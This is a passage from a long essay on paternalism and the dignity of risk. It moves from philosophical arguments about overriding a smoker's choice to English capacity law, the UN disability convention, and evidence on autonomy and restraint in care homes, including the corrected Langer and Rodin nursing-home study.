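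Ruth's case meets the condition about serious loss, and her cravings may make her choice at any given moment a poor protection against it. But the balcony is where she remembers her husband, so the habit expresses something that a seat belt does not. Lawmakers cannot examine every smoker's reasons, and Scanlon thinks that moral arguments about institutions have to use "normalized" values, which are rough estimates for whole categories of choice. Smoking might rank quite low on such an estimate. Her son cannot rely on that estimate, because he knows what the balcony means to her. Scanlon's account therefore counts more clearly against the son than against a general ban.

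Even a cigarette ban that helped smokers on balance would have a moral drawback. The philosophers Grill and Voigt have defended a ban, and Conly (2016), in *The case for banning cigarettes*, agreed that it is permissible but found their justification unclear. *Tobacco bans and smokers’ autonomy*, another response to Grill and Voigt, grants for the sake of argument that a ban would improve well-being overall, but still counts the infringement of smokers' autonomy as one of its main moral drawbacks.

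### Sovereignty over one's own life

If the only objection to overriding a person's choice is the harm it does, a large enough benefit could justify it. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg wanted firmer protection for such choices, and in *Harm to Self* (1986) he based it on ownership of one's own life.

1. Ruth's life belongs to her and to nobody else.
2. People have the authority to decide what happens to their own lives, for better or worse, as long as their choices are voluntary enough and do not wrongfully harm others.
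3. Ruth's choice to smoke meets both conditions.
4. So the harm to Ruth is never a good reason for a criminal law that stops her.

The word "never" makes this view distinctive. *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons* (Grill, 2010) analyses Feinberg's position as the view that a person's own good cannot count as a reason for limiting their liberty. On this view, a legislator may not weigh Ruth's three extra years against her liberty at all, even to conclude that her liberty matters more.

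Arneson finds this hard to reconcile with Feinberg's other views. Feinberg thought governments could tax cigarettes to discourage smoking, so he accepted that harm to smokers is a good reason for a tax. Arneson asks why it should stop being a reason when the legislature considers a criminal law. Feinberg's answer was that criminal punishment condemns people and usually coerces them far more than a tax does. That is a good argument for demanding stronger reasons before making something a crime, but it does not show that lawmakers should ignore harm to the smoker altogether.

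Arneson's main objection is that infringements of any right vary in size. Stealing a spare shirt button infringes the right not to be robbed, and a right against paternalism would be infringed by both a seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictated how everyone must live. He thinks it is fanatical to refuse a slight intrusion on principle when it would prevent a disaster. In his example, a young man called Tom wants to kill himself to express his disappointment that somebody else adopted the rabbit he wanted from an animal shelter. Tom is neither ill nor misinformed, and he knows he would get over it. Feinberg's principles seem to imply that nobody may use force to stop him.

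In real life, a person who talked as Tom does would nearly always be in a crisis, and soft paternalism would permit stopping him. But Arneson stipulates that Tom is not in one, and a right without exceptions has to hold even in unlikely cases. The example does seem to defeat the absolute version of sovereignty, but not what Arneson calls a weak right of autonomy, which other reasons can sometimes override. A weak right would let Tom's friends hold him back and could still protect Ruth, whose risk is smaller and more distant and comes from a habit that has a place in her life.

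Arneson also argues that a rule against paternalism is unfair. Some people make better decisions than others, largely because of luck in their genes and upbringing. Good choosers rarely need protection from themselves, so they lose little from such a rule, while bad choosers, who tend to be worse off already, lose help they could have used. Arneson therefore calls anti-paternalism an ideology of the good choosers. The charge is serious, but the people society has labelled bad choosers have also suffered most from paternalism. Jenny Hatch, for example, lost her home, her phone and her friends to people who doubted her judgment. Arneson's argument supports protective rules that apply to everyone, such as seat-belt laws, much better than it supports giving some people power over others.

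### The insult in being overruled

Sovereignty explains who gets to decide, but not why people so resent well-meant interference. Seana Shiffrin (2000) and Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), traced this resentment to the paternalist's attitude. *Self-Respect Paternalism* describes the attitude many recent writers have in mind as the paternalist's belief that he is more capable than the other person of handling matters that are properly that person's to control.

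1. A paternalist acts on the belief that he can manage some part of an adult's own affairs better than she can.
2. Acting on that belief treats her as less than an equal.
3. Treating adults as less than equals wrongs them, even when it benefits them.

In an example of Quong's, a man may reasonably feel patronised even though nobody loses any freedom. He asks a friend for a loan, and the friend, who is free to keep his money, refuses because he is sure that it would only do the man harm.

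But the paternalist's belief may be true. Conly argues that it is not disrespectful to estimate someone's abilities accurately and respond to them. Ruth's son might have seen his mother make bad decisions about her health for years, and it would be odd to call him disrespectful merely for noticing. David Enoch, who also defended a right to violate one's duty, therefore argued that the wrong lies in acting on the belief rather than in holding it. On this view, the son may hold any opinion of his mother's judgment, but he should not make that opinion his reason for running her life.

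That seems closer to what people resent. *Against Paternalism*, an essay on a libertarian website, gives the example of someone who "helps" a smoker to quit by throwing his cigarettes in the bin while he protests. The smoker wants to quit too, but the treatment is still disrespectful. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism*, traces the insult to a lack of recognition respect, the respect people are owed as persons, whatever their merits. He points out that people can deny each other this respect in many ways, so the insult is not unique to paternalism. He thinks paternalism has a special significance partly because it intrudes on areas that independent people usually control.

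Paternalism need not be insulting. *Self-Respect Paternalism* makes an exception for interventions that respond to a person's failure to see herself as other people's equal. If Ruth smoked because she thought a widow's health was not worth anyone's trouble, a son who fought that belief would be standing up for her.

A ban may also insult her less than her son does, although it coerces her more. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that general laws stigmatise people less than personal interventions do, because they do not depend on detailed information about any individual. Conly similarly describes errors of reasoning as a weakness that all people share. This argument is strongest for restrictions that affect nearly everyone. Smokers, however, are a minority, and Scanlon observed that people resent laws that brand them as incompetent when they merely value different things from the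 majority.

### Whether her good should count at all

Enoch and a fellow philosopher, Daniel Groll, tried to explain more precisely what is wrong with acting on the son's belief, using an idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In Raz's example, Ann, a banker, has to decide on an investment at the end of an exhausting day. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own assessment of the investment that evening, however good it looks, rather than a reason against the investment itself. Raz called this an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

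Groll applied the idea to a patient who does not want an operation. The doctor treats this wish as one factor in working out what would be good for the patient. The patient can object that the wish should have ended the discussion, whatever the medical benefits. In the same way, Ruth's refusal would make her three extra years the wrong reason for her son to act on, even if it did not outweigh them.

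Groll and Enoch both accept that paternalism is sometimes permissible, but van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, argues that this conflicts with their claim that a person's refusal excludes his own good as a reason to interfere. If Tom's refusal excludes his good, it does so however much good is at stake, and his friends must let him die. If a large enough benefit can override the refusal, then the refusal is weighed against the benefit like any ordinary reason and excludes nothing. A stronger version of the theory, which van Oosterum attributes to Jonathan Parry, handles Tom's case even less well. On that version, competent people can make their own good unavailable as a justification, much as they control the use of their property, so nothing about Tom's good could justify stopping him.

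Van Oosterum prefers to weigh the reasons directly. A person's good is always a reason to help her, her autonomy is a reason to hold back, and other facts, which he calls modifiers, make each reason stronger or weaker. Traffic, for instance, weakens a hungry driver's reason to go and get fried chicken without giving him a reason to dislike it. In Tom's case, the reason to stop him is stronger because the rest of his life is at stake, and the reason to hold back is weaker because his choice matters little even to him. By contrast, a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion is expressing a faith, so the reason to hold back may outweigh the reason to step in, even when her life is at stake.

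This gives sensible answers, but van Oosterum dismisses one compromise too quickly. A person's refusal might rule out her own good as a reason for others to interfere, but only up to some very high level of harm. He objects that any such threshold would be arbitrary or ambiguous, but the same is true of promises. Nobody can say exactly how bad an emergency must be to excuse missing a friend's wedding, but a slightly better party on the same day plainly does not, and a decent guest would not even compare the two. Ruth's son could treat her refusal in the same way. He would not weigh her pleasures against her risks each time she lit a cigarette, but he would still stop her from doing something as senseless as what Tom has in mind.

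### An adviser who predicts her regret

Now suppose Ruth has an adviser who has correctly predicted, nine times in ten, whether smokers like her would regret not quitting. The smokers themselves were right only six times in ten. The adviser predicts that at 70 Ruth will wish she had quit.

Mill's argument loses the most force because it relied on outsiders being worse judges, and on this question the outsider is better. It keeps a little force because regret is an imperfect measure of what is good for someone. People regret reasonable gambles that turned out badly, and a smoker who dies suddenly has no chance to regret anything. At 70, short of breath, Ruth may also give too little weight to ten years of pleasant evenings. But if an adviser could predict how well her whole life would go, including the evenings, Mill's argument would no longer apply in her case.

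The instrumental value of Ruth's choice shrinks for the same reason. Scanlon noted that this value depends on what other methods are available, which is why he might let his friends order for him in an exotic restaurant. The demonstrative value hardly changes, since no forecast can make the balcony mean less to her. The symbolic value depends on what other people do. Leaving the decision to a good adviser would mark Ruth as incompetent as long as other adults decide for themselves, but not if everyone began to leave such decisions to advisers.

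Sovereignty does not depend on forecasts. Arneson discusses a similar case, in which young people take up smoking because it suits their self-image, although they know that older smokers tend to regret it. He explains that on Feinberg's view their present choice stands because people have authority over their own futures, just as they may take on debts that they will later think unwise. Treating the older Ruth as a separate person with a claim against the younger one would make every mortgage and marriage an imposition on somebody else, even though it can seem hard on the older Ruth that she will have a cough from a choice she had no say in.

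Ruth can no longer complain that the adviser underrates her, since the adviser's estimate is accurate, but she can still object that being overruled is insulting. Being better at a decision does not by itself give anyone the authority to make it. A grandmaster watching two friends play chess may see that one of them is about to lose her queen, but he has no business moving the piece for her.

On van Oosterum's approach, the adviser's record strengthens the case for stepping in because it makes it more certain that quitting would benefit Ruth. It does not settle the matter, because he also counts how much the choice means to her. With three years of life at stake and a habit tied to her marriage, Ruth's case is much more closely balanced than Tom's.

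It also matters why Ruth will regret her choice. *Internal and External Paternalism* (2023) distinguishes between protecting what a person herself values and imposing values from outside, and treats the first as easier to justify. If Ruth wants above all to see her granddaughter grow up, and underestimates how likely smoking is to prevent it, the adviser would be correcting her by her own standards. But if she will regret smoking because her priorities change, and at 70 she cares more about health than she does now, an adviser who overrules her is enforcing values that she does not yet hold and may see no reason to adopt.

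Knowing more also gives the adviser new ways to steer Ruth. In an example on a London School of Economics blog, Ursula has decided to apply to a place called Middling. Her friend Tina could hinder that decision by delaying the application, or distort Ursula's comparison of Middling with a rival, Cachet, by making misleading remarks about Cachet's social life. An adviser who exaggerated the risks of smoking would distort Ruth's judgment in the same way, even if the exaggeration led her to the right answer.

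The honest course is to tell Ruth the prediction and the adviser's record. She might then decide to defer, as Scanlon does in the restaurant, and she would still be exercising authority over her life. If she understands all this and lights another cigarette anyway, her son can no longer use her ignorance to justify taking the packet away. He would have to show that three more years are valuable enough to justify overriding her decision about her own life.

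## Checking that the choice is the person's own

The argument about Ruth assumed that the decision to go on smoking is her own. In real cases somebody has to check this, and should do so before asking whether the decision is good. If Ruth had misunderstood her doctor, or a relative had frightened her into refusing help, soft paternalism might justify stepping in. Otherwise only hard paternalism could justify it. People who start with the outcome, because a bad decision is easier to see than a faulty process of deciding, tend to treat the bad decision as proof that the process was faulty.

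### The test in English law

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, a person has or lacks capacity for a particular decision at a particular time. A woman may be able to decide what to eat but not whether to sell her house, or she may be able to decide about the house in March but not in June.

The Act presumes that everyone has capacity, so a doctor or council that doubts a person's capacity must show that she lacks it. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise, or before all practicable steps to help her decide have failed. Those steps might include finding an interpreter, turning off the television or coming back after lunch.

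If doubt remains, the assessor asks whether she can do four things:

1. Understand the information relevant to the decision, including the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding.
2. Retain that information long enough to decide. Forgetting it by the evening does not matter.
3. Use or weigh the information in reaching a decision.
4. Communicate the decision by any means, such as blinking or squeezing a hand.

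A person who fails at any one of these lacks capacity, but only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain causes the failure. A man who never opens his bank statements because they bore him does not lack capacity. If a person lacks capacity to make a decision, somebody else makes it in their best interests, after considering whether a less restrictive option would do.

Ruth passes easily. She can explain the risk, remembers what her doctor told her and has weighed it against her evenings on the balcony. Conly would point out that she may not vividly imagine being ill, but English judges don't require that. A person needs to understand the main points. If the law required people to imagine the consequences vividly, almost nobody could competently decide to have a child.

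Weighing is the hardest of the four to test. An assessor can check understanding by asking Ruth to explain the risk in her own words, but no similar check shows how she weighed it. Someone who gives a risk little weight can look much like someone who cannot give it any. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether different facts would change the decision. If Ruth would stop after a diagnosis of early lung disease, the risk is affecting her decision, even if less than her son would like.

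### What an unwise choice can show

The Act forbids treating someone as incapable "merely" because they made an unwise decision, so the decision can still serve as a warning. The Act's 2007 Code of Practice advises further enquiry when someone repeatedly makes unwise decisions that expose them to serious harm or exploitation, or makes one that is obviously irrational or out of character. Parts of the Code are badly out of date, according to *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*, a post on the specialist legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, but this advice still fits the wording of the Act.

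Suppose a careful retired accountant gives £20,000 to a man he met at a bus stop. His daughter has good reason to ask questions, and they should be about how he decided. She could ask whether he knows how much money he has left and what he thinks the man will do with the gift. He might reply that he has a year to live, has enough to pay for his care and wants to do one reckless, kind thing before he dies. She may still think the gift foolish, but she has learned that the choice was his own.

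A choice's foolishness alone cannot show that it isn't the person's own. If it could, nobody could ever make a competent bad choice. Anyone who wanted to overrule an informed adult could claim that she must have failed to weigh the risk, and so present hard paternalism as soft.

Professionals who assess capacity only when they disagree with a decision will also wrongly doubt some people who refuse and miss some who cannot really consent. A patient who refuses an operation may face an assessment, while one who agrees to it without understanding it will probably just have the operation.

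### *CC v KK*

A case from 2012 shows how these principles can change an outcome. KK was 82 and had Parkinson's disease, vascular dementia and paralysis down her left side. After her husband died she moved to a rented bungalow, where carers visited her. In July 2011 she went into a nursing home for emergency respite care after a urinary tract infection, and the local authority did not let her go home. Hirst, the barrister who represented KK, reports in *The ability to choose* that seven assessments had found that she lacked the capacity to decide where to live. All the assessors thought she did not understand the risks of going home.

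They had some evidence. KK called her emergency lifeline 1,097 times between January and July 2011, more than five times a day, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *CC v KK & STCC* (2012), a barristers' summary that reproduces much of the judgment. She also needed reminders to eat and drink.

Mr Justice Baker heard KK give evidence in court and disagreed with every professional in the case. She knew that she would need carers four times a day, that she might be lonely, and that nights alone would be more dangerous. She told him that if she fell over and died on the floor, "then I die on the floor". The assessors thought she could not understand the danger, but Baker thought she understood it and cared more about being at home.

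Baker also found that the assessors had in effect asked KK to compare the nursing home with a bungalow and little help. He held that she should have been comparing it with a bungalow and all practicable support, and that the authority had never worked out what this support would be. Written reminders or a night sitter for the first few weeks might have reduced the lifeline calls. KK could hardly weigh the consequences of going home before anyone had told her what help she would have there, so the authority's failure to plan had made her look less capable than she was.

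Baker warned of what an earlier judge had called the "protection imperative". Professionals who look after a vulnerable person may feel drawn towards the safer outcome and so fail to assess her capacity with detachment. In KK's case, an assessor who values physical safety more than KK does might take that difference as a sign that she cannot weigh the risk. The decision would then pass to people who choose what is best for her, and who also value physical safety. Baker warned equally against letting sympathy for someone's wish to go home lead to a finding that she has capacity.

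Some of his reasoning is less convincing. KK had sometimes skipped her daily visits to the bungalow because of bad weather, and he called this "clear evidence" that she could weigh information. It is some evidence, but staying in on a wet day is a much simpler decision than living alone at night, and capacity for one does not establish capacity for the other. He also said that most people in her position would probably share her attitude to dying on the floor. This is a fair answer to professionals who found her remark alarming, but it is risky as evidence of capacity, because the same reasoning would count against someone with more unusual values. 39 Essex Chambers describe as "forbidden" the idea that people are more likely to have capacity the closer their views are to the assessor's.

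The result did not depend on either point. The authority had to prove that KK lacked capacity and had not done so. Baker did not have to find that going home was wise. Hirst reports that KK went home.

### People who do not pass

*Resisting Care* (Kitzinger, 2022) describes "Hattie", a 94-year-old care home resident who went to court to return to her own house and lost. But a person who loses the right to make a decision may still be allowed to take some risks. *Court of Protection judge backs trial period of 92-year-old being cared for* (Local Government Lawyer, 2022) reports that a council wanted a woman to stay in a care home, but the judge, deciding what was best for her, approved a trial of care at home because the danger was "a manageable risk".

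The UK Supreme Court has since given more weight to the views of people who lack capacity. Under its 2014 decision in *Cheshire West*, people who were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave were generally deprived of their liberty, even if they seemed content. Somebody independent therefore had to authorise the arrangement. On 2 June 2026 the court unanimously overruled that decision. It held that someone without legal capacity may still validly consent to such restrictions if she is aware of her surroundings, has a basic understanding of her situation and shows that she accepts it. The passages quoted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) make clear that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt.

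Under the ruling, a resident's contentment carries weight, but fewer people will check where it comes from. Chambers and Partners' *Supreme Court judgment on deprivation of liberty* (2026), a briefing for families and care providers, predicts that fewer residents will get independent scrutiny and, in some cases, legal aid. It urges particular care with residents who are on sedating medication, have become institutionalised or are afraid to say what they feel, and warns against treating silence as consent.

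### The UN convention and supported decision-making

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity means being able to hold rights and to exercise them, for example by signing a lease. It differs from mental capacity, which is a person's skill at making decisions. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the UN body of experts that monitors the convention, interprets the article in *General comment No. 1 (2014)* as forbidding governments to take away people's legal capacity because they lack mental capacity. It therefore rejects capacity tests altogether.

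Part of this is already in English law, which does not let anyone infer incapacity from a diagnosis alone or from a bad decision alone. The dispute is over tests of whether a person can understand and weigh information. The committee objects that governments apply these tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that the tests depend on the assumption that what goes on inside a mind can be measured accurately.

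Both objections have some force against the English test. Incapacity counts only when an impairment causes it, so a person with dementia who thinks badly about a risk may lose the right to take it, while a healthy person who refuses to think about it at all keeps that right. In KK's case, a judge who listened to her did not accept the conclusion of seven assessments.

The committee wants supported decision-making instead, which means helping a person reach and express her own decision. She might choose a trusted friend to go through the options with her, talk to someone who has faced the same choice, or write down in advance what she wants. A bank might provide a sign-language interpreter. Supporters should learn to follow unusual ways of communicating, even ones very few people understand. The person may refuse support or change her supporter. If others cannot find out what she wants after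 significant efforts, they should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than on what they think is good for her.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities also does not accept support as an addition to guardianship. It wants governments to abolish every system in which one person decides for another. Its original definition of such systems required three features: they removed a person's legal capacity, allowed others to appoint a decision-maker against the person's will, and relied on the person's objective best interests. In 2018 the committee changed the "and" to "or", so a guardian who faithfully follows a person's wishes may still fall under the ban. The committee was still pressing governments on this in 2025. In remarks on Finland collected by the International Disability Alliance (2025), it noted with concern the large number of disabled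 people under guardianship there.

Emergencies are the most obvious difficulty. Suppose a man with a high fever refuses antibiotics because he thinks the nurses are poisoning him. His sister explains that they are not, and he still refuses. The committee insists on respect for people's decisions "at all times, including in crisis situations", which seems to mean letting him die because of a delusion. A defender could reply that he also wants to live, and that treating him is the best interpretation of his will as a whole. Treating him is surely right, but to justify it this way, someone has to decide that a false belief has distorted his refusal so that it does not express his real will. This is very close to asking whether he can use the relevant information. The committee also reserved "best interpretation" for people whose will others cannot determine, and this man is clearly stating his.

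Another objection concerns people who cannot express a decision at all, such as a woman in a coma. Somebody else must choose for her, whatever the law calls it. The committee's defenders can answer that the standard for choosing still matters. Her brother might choose a noisy flat near her friends if he asks what she would want, but a quiet home with a garden if he asks what is good for her. The difference is smaller in England, where anyone deciding in a person's best interests must consider her wishes, feelings and values. Asking what she would want also gives no answer if nothing in her life bears on the choice.

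Support can also turn into control, as when a friend who helps a man understand his options starts choosing for him. The committee foresaw this and wants outsiders to be able to challenge a supporter who doesn't follow the person's will. Whoever hears the challenge will have to tell the man's own wishes from the friend's, and that again means examining how the man reached his decision.

The committee is most convincing about how much help a person should get before anyone judges their capacity. If the authority had followed this approach with KK, it would have focused on planning her care at home instead of repeatedly assessing her, and she might have gone back months sooner. The committee is less convincing when it rules out substitute decisions altogether. An open test that puts the burden of proof on whoever doubts the person's capacity, and allows an appeal to a judge, is easier to challenge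 than a similar judgment that someone makes without admitting it.

### Australia's right to take personal risks

Australia's aged care law includes the dignity of risk, though it doesn't use that phrase. Under section 23 of the Aged Care Act 2024, which came into force on 1 November 2025, people who use government-funded aged care have a right to make decisions about their services, money and possessions, to get support in making those decisions if they need it, and to have other people respect those decisions. The same subsection, which Merri-bek City Council's *A new Aged Care Act for the rights of older people* prints in full, adds a right to "take personal risks, including in pursuit of the individual's quality of life". This right specifically includes risks taken for social participation and for intimate and sexual relationships.

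Perske would have recognised the last of these from Bö and Marie, the couple at the Örebro workshop. But the clause leaves out his requirements that risks be "prudent" and in proportion to a person's abilities. Its limit is the word "personal", which excludes risks to others, such as a resident smoking in bed and endangering everyone on the corridor. The clause also has no capacity test, so it gives a care home no guidance on what to do about a resident who seems not to understand the danger she is in.

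Older people who think a provider has ignored these rights can complain to the Complaints Commissioner, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Guide to Aged Care Law*. Such a law would help the diabetic veteran who wanted his chocolate cake mainly by requiring the care home to explain its refusal.

### Fluctuating capacity

Some people can make a decision at nine in the morning but not at four in the afternoon. If the decision can wait, as the sale of a house usually can, the answer is to ask them in the morning. Daily decisions about food, money or going out are harder, because a single rule for the whole day would either deny the person choices they can make or leave them unprotected when they can't decide.

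A person's decisions may also depend on one another. Mondaq (2020) describes PWK, a 24-year-old man with autism and a mild learning disability, whose capacity to do several things "all hangs together". Assessing each decision separately could give a misleading picture of someone like him.

Planning ahead gives the person more control. While she is well, a woman who has had several manic episodes might ask her sister to hold her bank cards whenever she has gone two nights without sleep. The UN committee supports such plans and thinks the person should say when they take effect, without any assessment of her capacity. Sleeplessness is a good trigger because the sister can observe it. But on the third day the woman may demand her cards back, and her sister must then choose between two instructions from the same person. There is a better case for following the earlier one, since the woman gave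 it to deal with exactly this demand.

### Saying one thing and doing another

After some brain injuries, a man can explain in an interview why he must turn off the gas, and then leave it on every evening. A test based only on conversation will miss this problem. It is hard to assess because healthy people also fail to do what they say. Ruth might promise herself that she'll smoke only five cigarettes a day and then smoke fifteen, but nobody would conclude that she cannot decide whether to smoke.

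Someone who can describe a risk but doesn't act on it may be choosing to take it, or he may be unable to use what he knows when it matters. It helps to watch him in his own kitchen, show him where his actions differ from what he said, and see whether a note by the cooker changes what he does. If he is surprised every time and the note makes no difference, he may be unable to use the information even though he can recite it.

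KK's lifeline calls raised the same question, since she said she knew the service was not for a chat. Baker noted that nobody had reported her using the telephone in a similar way during her daily visits home. But much of the trouble had been at night, so daytime visits were an incomplete trial. Baker's better point was that overusing an alarm is weak evidence of whether someone can decide where to live.

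### Undue influence

A person may pass every part of the capacity test and still be expressing someone else's choice. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Protecting autonomy* (2026) reports the case of X, a woman who had escaped from her husband and given the police detailed accounts of his abuse. She later insisted she was going back to him of her own free will. She had a seat on a coach to Heathrow and a flight that evening, and the police feared he would kill her.

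The police accepted that X had capacity. She had no impairment of her mind or brain, so the Mental Capacity Act did not apply. They instead asked the High Court to use its inherent jurisdiction, a power to protect vulnerable adults where no statute does. Mr Justice Hayden, reached by telephone, barred her from leaving the country for a limited period. A detective sergeant had described the aim as giving her "some breathing space". By the next hearing she was working with the police and support agencies, and had accepted that the journey would probably have ended in her death.

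Her later agreement supports the decision but does not prove it was right, because someone who has just left one group of insistent people may go along with the next. The evidence from before the order is stronger. She insisted on going, which contradicted everything she had told the police, but she never withdrew her allegations, and there were signs of threats and family pressure.

Family members put pressure on one another all the time, so the law needs a way to separate undue influence from ordinary persuasion. The UN committee looks for fear, aggression, threats, deception or manipulation in the relationship between a disabled person and a supporter. The same signs are useful elsewhere. A fraudster, for example, uses deception to get a competent adult to send him money. A brother who argues all afternoon that Ruth should keep smoking shows none of these signs, and she remains free to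 agree with him. The committee adds that protection against undue influence must respect "the right to take risks and make mistakes".

The inherent jurisdiction can also restrict a person much more than X's short travel ban, which left her to make her own decision once the pressure had eased. In December 2018 Hayden used the jurisdiction to make Douglas Meyers live in a care home, and barred him from living with his son or in the bungalow that had been his home for 40 years. Keeping a man out of his own home takes away much of the choice the order is supposed to protect, so a court should want stronger evidence that somebody else is controlling him, and should first consider whether it can restrain that person instead.

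## Weighing the harm prevented against the harm of protecting

A capacity assessment establishes who should decide, but that person still has to judge whether a restriction is worth it. If a care home resident cannot decide for herself whether to walk to the garden alone, someone must compare the danger of a fall with the loss of the walk. A resident who can decide may want the same comparison before agreeing to wait for an escort. Van Oosterum treats autonomy as one reason among several, and anyone who shares that view needs to know how much good a restriction does.

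Carers and managers tend to make this comparison badly, because they have good records of injuries and almost none of lost freedom.

### Why lost freedom goes unrecorded

If a resident falls on the garden path, a nurse writes a report and the family asks why she was alone, but if staff keep her in a chair all summer so that she won't fall, there is no incident to report. A 2012 German trial by Köpke, Mühlhauser and colleagues, *Effect of a Guideline-Based Multicomponent Intervention on Use of Physical Restraints*, shows the same difference. The nursing homes already recorded falls in their routine systems, "as legally required", but to count the residents behind bed rails or in belts, the researchers sent observers round the homes in the morning, at noon and in the evening.

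Fear of blame adds to the imbalance. Murray, Gillis and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 600 health staff in Nova Scotia for *Developing Dignity of Risk Education*. Most knew little or nothing about the dignity of risk, but most thought it at least moderately important to put into practice. Most named "a hyperfocus on safety culture", paternalistic attitudes, fear of liability and ageism as barriers. Some also mentioned patients' cognitive problems and a lack of support from managers and colleagues. They thought written policies and more skill in discussing risk with caregivers would help.

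The survey shows what staff believe, not how often they are sued, but the belief alone is enough to change what they do. A nurse who expects to be blamed if someone falls, but not if they spend a dull summer indoors, has a reason to forbid a walk even when she thinks it worthwhile. Bolinger argued for holding back on the ground that wrongly interfering is usually the worse mistake, but wrongly holding back is worse for the nurse's career.

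Residents seldom correct the imbalance by complaining. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* (Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) quotes one study's finding that residents put up with their treatment because they depended on the staff and "were afraid of being disliked or seen as whiners".

Researchers also concentrate on bodily harm. *Understanding Risks in the Care of People With Dementia* (Bhaskaran, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies of hospital care published between 1992 and 2024. Most dealt with physical dangers such as falls, infections and malnutrition. Few considered psychological, social or spiritual harm, the ethics of restricting people, or the possible benefits of taking risks. Only one study formally defined risk, as "the likelihood of an unwanted event occurring". By that definition, keeping patients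 behind bed rails against their wishes is also a risk.

Some of this emphasis is reasonable. People go to hospital because they are ill, and in one of the 61 studies the odds of falling were 4.7 times as high for patients with dementia as for other patients. The reviewers also searched for words such as "risk", "hazard" and "protect", so they may have missed research on boredom or loneliness that used none of them. But in one of their examples, some hospitals use identifiable vests for patients who might wander, which can stigmatise those patients. A hospital that counted only missing patients would overlook this harm.

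Homes should keep counting falls, which are common in care facilities and cause considerable illness and death, according to *Interventions for preventing falls in older people in care facilities* (2025). They could also record whom they restrict, for how long, and what that person would otherwise have been doing.

### Autonomy and well-being in care homes

Bradshaw and colleagues reviewed 30 reports covering 2,668 people to find out whether residents who feel free are better off. Nineteen reports had quantitative results, which they pooled, and 11 had interviews or similar material. Residents who felt more autonomous scored higher on measures of wellness (r = 0.33), and those who felt more controlled scored lower (r = −0.16).

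A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. If both scores follow a bell curve, an r of 0.33 means that about 61 of every 100 residents with above-average autonomy also have above-average wellness, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. That is a fairly large link for research of this kind. The link with control is small, since about 45 of every 100 residents who feel more controlled than average have above-average wellness.

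The result for control also comes from fewer studies, eight instead of 18. There were signs that small studies had exaggerated it, though Bradshaw and colleagues thought those signs might be an artefact. Feeling controlled had no link with physical well-being (r = 0.02), and its link with overall wellness was about zero in all-female samples.

A more serious problem is that the studies' measures of control included "amotivation", meaning a lack of any drive to act, and the frustration of basic psychological needs. Both had clear negative correlations with wellness (r = −0.27 and −0.25). Acting because of outside pressure or reward, which is closer to what most people mean by being controlled, had almost no correlation with it (r = −0.04). A resident without drive may be depressed, in which case the researchers partly correlated low mood with itself.

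Even a strong correlation would not show that freedom makes residents happier. Staff may allow more freedom to people who are already cheerful and fit. A well-run home may offer both more choice and better care. Residents in low spirits may give gloomy answers about both choice and mood. Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledge that their figures cannot establish cause. They found only two randomised trials, too few and too different to pool. Supporting residents' autonomy reduced anxiety in one and improved physical activity in the other.

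The interviews show more clearly what residents dislike, and much of it has little to do with danger. One resident who wanted the toilet was told "you just went a couple of hours ago". Some had to go to bed at six in the evening. Such rules may save staff time but are unlikely to prevent many injuries, so a home could drop them without a difficult trade-off. Other residents were content to give up tasks such as preparing food, and one said of being dependent on others, "that is a feeling of safety". So the same help can be a loss to one person and a comfort to another, depending partly on whether they chose it.

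### Langer and Rodin's nursing-home experiment

An experiment can test whether choice makes a difference by giving some residents more of it and comparing them with others. Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin reported the most famous such experiment in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They suspected that nursing home residents were debilitated partly because they had almost no decisions to make.

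*Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, in the World Database of Happiness, describes an experiment on two floors of a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. At a meeting on each floor, the administrator emphasised the residents' responsibility for themselves on the fourth floor and the staff's responsibility for them on the second. Fourth-floor residents also got choices to make and a plant to look after, while on the second floor the staff made the decisions and tended the plants. The fourth-floor residents then did significantly better on alertness, active participation and general well-being.

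A follow-up 18 months later made the experiment famous. Seven of the 47 residents in the responsibility group (15 percent) had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the other group (30 percent). But the published statistics were wrong. A correction a year later, quoted in Hall's *Hotels and houseplants*, reduced the z-score from 3.14 to 1.73 and called the result "only marginally significant". A z-score of 1.73 means that a difference at least this large would turn up about eight times in a hundred even if the treatment did nothing. In 2014 Christopher Green, a psychologist at York University in Toronto, ran a more common test on the raw counts and got 2.84, short of the 3.84 that psychologists conventionally require.

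Few people noticed the correction. Hall reports that it may have been cited as few as three times, while the follow-up has been cited more than 900 times. The recent paper *The distinctiveness of human aging II* still cites Langer and Rodin's work as having demonstrated health benefits.

Hall goes too far in concluding that there was no true effect on mortality. Halving the death rate would be an enormous benefit, but a study of 91 people is too small to distinguish it from luck. His objection to the design is stronger, because Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors rather than individuals, so a kinder nurse or a sunnier corridor on the fourth floor could have produced the same result. They picked two floors with similar residents and chosen at random which got which treatment, but randomizing only two floors does little to balance other differences between them. The World Database of Happiness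 also lists a non-response rate of 51 percent for the part of the study it catalogues.

The experiment is also limited as evidence for the dignity of risk because nobody on the fourth floor had to take any serious risk. Even a flawless version would show that responsibility is good for people, but not that the freedom to walk alone is worth the risk of a broken hip.

### Trials of removing physical restraints

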